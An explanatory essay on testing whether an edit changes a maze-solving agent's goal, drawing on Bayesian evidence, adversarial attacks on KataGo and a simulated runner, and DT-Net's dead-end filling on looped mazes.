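A mouse whose goal is now T goes up two squares, right two, up two and left two. A mouse with the old habit takes the same first four steps, then keeps going right and ends in the top-right corner. A mouse that is only pulled toward T goes up two squares and stops at the wall below T.

A program could search for many mazes like this one, using the controls from the previous section to model the explanations. The unedited network with real cheese on T represents a replaced goal, the shallow edit represents a pull, and the unedited network with no cheese represents the old habit. The program scores a maze by how often the three controls end up in different places. The tester runs the edited mouse only after the list of mazes is final. Its results need no correction for selection because they did not influence which mazes the program picked. The tester can also use the same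 list for every edit with the same targets.

Mini and colleagues did something like this by hand with the unedited mouse. They lengthened the walk from the decision square to the cheese in one maze while keeping the straight-line distances the same. The mouse became far less likely to go for the cheese, so its choice did not depend on straight-line distance alone.

However, such mazes test only explanations already proposed, while looking at failures can suggest new ones. Mini and colleagues at first expected to find a cheese goal and a top-right goal, and they dismissed as exceptions the mazes that fitted neither, such as seed 0. They later called this a mistake and concluded that the mouse's goals were richer than those two.

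A failure found by search can suggest why an edit fails, but the same failure can't also test that explanation. If a tester sees the mouse fail next to a long corridor and suspects that corridors are the cause, the next step is to check this on new mazes, some with corridors and some without.

### Eighty in a hundred, or eight in ten

Under Bayes' rule, each kind of result multiplies the odds of one explanation over another by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is under the first explanation than under the second.

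In random mazes the two explanations may predict similar success rates, because many mazes require no real detour. Suppose the rate should be 85 per cent if the goal was replaced and 75 per cent if there is only a pull, and the edited mouse reaches T in 80 of 100 mazes. The likelihood ratio is

(0.85 / 0.75)⁸⁰ · (0.15 / 0.25)²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

A tester who began with even odds would now favour the pull by 55 per cent to 45, which is hardly a finding. In mazes picked because the explanations disagree, the predicted rates might be 85 and 10 per cent. Eight successes in ten then give

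(0.85 / 0.10)⁸ · (0.15 / 0.90)² ≈ 757,000.

The table adds two other possible results.

| Result | Rate if the goal was replaced | Rate if there is only a pull | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 of 100 random mazes | 85% | 75% | 1.2 to 1 for the pull |
| 85 of 100 random mazes | 85% | 75% | 20 to 1 for the replaced goal |
| 8 of 10 chosen mazes | 85% | 10% | 757,000 to 1 for the replaced goal |
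| 2 of 10 chosen mazes | 85% | 10% | 23,000 to 1 for the pull |

Eighty successes is an unlucky result because it lies halfway between the two predictions. Random mazes will often give a clearer result than that, but their evidence accumulates slowly. If the goal was replaced, one chosen maze provides as much evidence on average as about 50 random ones.

The comparison slightly understates the evidence random mazes can provide, because it uses only their overall average. Rates of 85 and 75 per cent would arise if the two explanations made different predictions in about 13 of every 100 random mazes and the same prediction in the rest. A tester could identify those 13 in advance and look at them separately. If the mouse reached T in 11 of them, the likelihood ratio would be over 400 million to 1. Sorting the random mazes would then be enough, without a search. Search becomes worthwhile when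 informative mazes are so rare that a random set will probably contain none.

The huge ratios also depend on assumptions. If the true rates in the chosen mazes were 60 and 30 per cent, eight successes in ten would give only 84 to 1, which is still strong. A more serious problem is that the ten mazes may not be independent. If they are all small variants of one maze, the ten results may count for little more than one, and a single success gives a ratio of 8.5. The calculation also compares only the explanations the tester put into it. An edit that changed where the network registers the cheese, for example, would produce the same successes as a replaced goal.

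### Losing at Go without wanting to lose

The edited mouse's failure in a searched layout is not safe evidence that its goal stayed the same, as an attack on the Go program KataGo shows. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. Researchers trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned to let KataGo build a ring of stones and then surround the ring, which KataGo fails to defend in time. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the adversary wins 97.3 per cent of games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level.

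The adversaries play Go badly enough that amateurs can beat them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that a member of the research team learned their strategy and used it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo loses these games because it misjudges whether a ring of stones is safe, and nobody takes the losses as a sign that it aims at something other than winning. An edited mouse could likewise have T as its goal and still misjudge certain mazes.

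The more powerful the search, the less finding a failure reveals about the goal, because a powerful search will find some failure in almost any network. By Bayes' rule, if the search finds a failure for 95 per cent of the edits that replaced the goal and for all of the edits that did not, then finding one changes the odds that an edit replaced the goal by a factor of only 1.05. The evidence has to come from details such as where the mouse went and how ordinary the maze was.

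In a second attack on KataGo, Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary that gets it to give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where the rules then prevent it from taking one back. The adversary won 91 per cent of its games against a version of KataGo from December 2023. No sensible alternative goal would explain the gift, so it looks like a plain error. When a failing mouse goes straight to the top-right corner, the old goal is an obvious explanation, so the failure is much better evidence that this goal survived.

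The Go work also shows that a program repaired against one attack can still lose to variants of it. From December 2022, KataGo's developer added positions with rings of stones to its training, and the program then defended well against the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues trained the adversary further against a repaired program, and a slight variant of the old strategy raised its win rate from 0 to 92 per cent. This extra training took 8 per cent as much computation as the defence. After later repairs, a new adversary with a larger ring still beat the May 2024 version in 56 per cent of games, even when KataGo searched very deeply.

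The same could happen with an edit. If someone strengthens it until the mouse reaches T in every maze a search found, success in those mazes is no longer evidence that the edit works in general, so the tester has to search again.

### Is the maze just strange?

An agent may also fail simply because an input is unfamiliar. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to check this. In one of the paper's games, a simulated humanoid has to run past a blocker to a finish line. A normal blocker won 47 per cent of the time. An adversary trained against the runner won 86 per cent, although it only lay on the ground in contorted positions.

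The runner had never seen an opponent lying down, yet a blocker that lay limp or moved at random beat it less than 1 per cent of the time. The adversary had therefore found something more specific than unfamiliar behaviour. In a penalty shoot-out, limp or random opponents won up to half the time, so unfamiliarity may explain more there.

Gleave and colleagues then hid the adversary from the runner by replacing its view of the opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. The runner won 99 per cent of the time. Evidently it could still run and still headed for the line, and seeing the adversary had been disrupting it. Hiding a normal blocker made the runner do worse.

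Both checks also work for mazes. A tester who finds a failure in a strange layout can run the mouse in equally strange layouts that did not come from a search. If the mouse does well in those, strangeness alone did not cause the failure.

For the second check, the tester keeps the route from S to T and swaps walls only on the side branches. If the mouse fails in nearly all the variants, the route itself probably causes the failures, perhaps because it includes a long detour. If the mouse fails only in the layout that the search found, the failure depends on an incidental detail of the picture and is weak evidence about where the mouse is trying to go.

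### Failures that a good edit should inherit

The original mouse missed real cheese in about 1,500 of Mini and colleagues' 5,239 mazes with a decision square. If an edit makes the network treat T exactly as it treats cheese, the edited mouse should often ignore T too.

This means that some apparent failures mildly support the edit, and that a perfect score would be suspicious. If an edited mouse reached T in every one of those mazes, it would be better at seeking T than the unedited network was at seeking cheese, so the edit would probably be working in some other way.

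It matters whether the mouse fails in the same mazes with and without the edit, and the two failure totals alone can't show this. Suppose that in 100 mazes the unedited mouse misses real cheese on T in 29, and the edited mouse misses T in 35. If the two sets of failures were independent, they would overlap in about ten mazes. If the edited mouse keeps the network's habits, they should overlap in nearly all of the 29, leaving about six failures that occur only with the edit.

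A tester could also reuse the regression that predicts from three distances whether the mouse will reach the cheese. The tester would fit it to runs with real cheese, then put in the distances to T and check whether it also predicts the edited mouse's successes. If it does, the edited mouse responds to T much as the original responded to cheese. If the edited mouse fails mostly in mazes where the regression predicts success, the edit is doing something different, even if the overall success rate is the same as the original's.

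The comparison has to use mazes of the same kind, because the original mouse would do better in mazes where the cheese is on the way to the corner than in mazes with a decision square. A faithful edit should too.

### Networks that had never seen a loop

Some explanations make the same predictions in every maze the usual generator can produce, so only mazes it cannot produce can distinguish them. The best example comes from networks trained entirely on loop-free mazes.

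Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested two networks that other researchers had trained. Each network takes in a picture of a maze with the start and end marked and draws the path between them, rather than moving through the maze step by step. An answer counts as correct only if it is a shortest valid path. Both networks had trained on 50,000 loop-free 9-by-9 mazes in which the start was always at a dead end.

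One of them, DT-Net, had mastered the task by the usual standards. It repeats the same block of computation as many times as the user chooses, and with 3,000 repetitions it solved all 100 test mazes at each size up to 99 by 99. It had trained only on mazes up to 9 by 9, so it seemed to have learned a general method.

Knutson and colleagues then added loops by opening each remaining wall between neighbouring rooms with a fixed probability. Both networks' accuracy fell rapidly as loops became more common, and letting DT-Net compute for longer did not help.

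DT-Net's wrong answers revealed that its method was dead-end filling, a simple way to solve a loop-free maze. Dead-end filling blocks off every dead end, then any new dead ends this creates, until only the path from start to end is left. A loop contains no dead ends, so the method never removes it. For example, opening the top of the fourth column in the straight maze turns the outer edge of the grid into a loop. Dead-end filling would then return all 16 squares of the edge, although the shortest path from S to T has only five. Across 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, DT-Net's output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8 per cent of the time, including when both were wrong.

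Tests on loop-free mazes could not have distinguished dead-end filling from a method that searches for the shortest path, because both always give the right answer on such mazes. Using more or larger random mazes would not have helped.

Knutson and colleagues also trained new networks on mazes with a few loops. They opened each remaining wall with a probability of 1 per cent, which puts a loop in about 15 per cent of 9-by-9 mazes, and overall accuracy jumped. They suspect that the networks had switched to a different method but could not identify it. The networks also became worse at larger mazes.

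A smaller change, no longer always placing the start at a dead end, lowered accuracy on 9-by-9 mazes without loops from 100 to 72 per cent for DT-Net and from 100 to 94 per cent for the other network. These errors are more puzzling because dead-end filling solves such mazes easily, so it cannot explain them. The only clear pattern the researchers found was that errors were more common when the start had more open neighbours.

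Of these two results, the one from mazes with loops is more informative, because a specific explanation predicts the exact wrong answer that DT-Net gives. The errors in mazes with an unusual start show little more than that the network is sensitive to something absent from its training. A searched layout from outside the generator could produce either kind of result, so the tester needs an explanation that predicts the mouse's path as well as its failure.

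Knutson and colleagues suggest that the failures on loops may be a case of goal misgeneralization. That is debatable, because DT-Net would behave the same way whether it had learned the goal "remove the dead ends" instead of "find the shortest path", or had the right goal and a method that only works without loops. The edited mouse is easier to interpret because it can end up at a recognisable wrong destination, which is a better reason to say that its goal is wrong.

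### Failures in mazes that never occur

One could reasonably argue for testing only mazes that the generator can produce. Training shapes a network's behaviour only in mazes like those it trained on. Its behaviour elsewhere may be an accident of its weights and may not reflect any particular goal. Every network fails in some sufficiently odd layout, so a failure there does not distinguish a bad edit from a good one. And if people will use the edit only in Procgen mazes, a failure in a maze with loops does no harm.

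*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* takes a similar position. Unlike earlier work on attacking trained agents, it did not allow the adversary to create situations outside the agent's training distribution, so all the failures it found could happen in ordinary use. Knutson and colleagues, who did test outside the training distribution, list as a limitation that it is unclear which changes to the test mazes are reasonable.

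The objection holds for reliability, because failures in mazes that never occur should not lower anyone's estimate of how often the edit works in mazes that do. It is less convincing as a point about goals. We ask whether a goal has changed, instead of just measuring a success rate, to predict what the agent will do in untested conditions. If "it seeks T" is true only in familiar mazes, it adds little to the success rate in those mazes.

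We can use the reference agent to judge how much a strange failure counts. If that agent also does badly with real cheese on T, the maze is too unfamiliar, and the objection stands.

A tester can also try to make the strange maze more ordinary by closing one loop at a time, and rerunning the mouse after each change, until the maze is one the usual generator could have drawn. If the mouse still fails, the objection no longer applies, because the failure can occur in normal use. If the mouse succeeds as soon as the last loop closes, the failure has to do with loops and is little evidence of how the edited mouse behaves in the mazes the edit was designed for.
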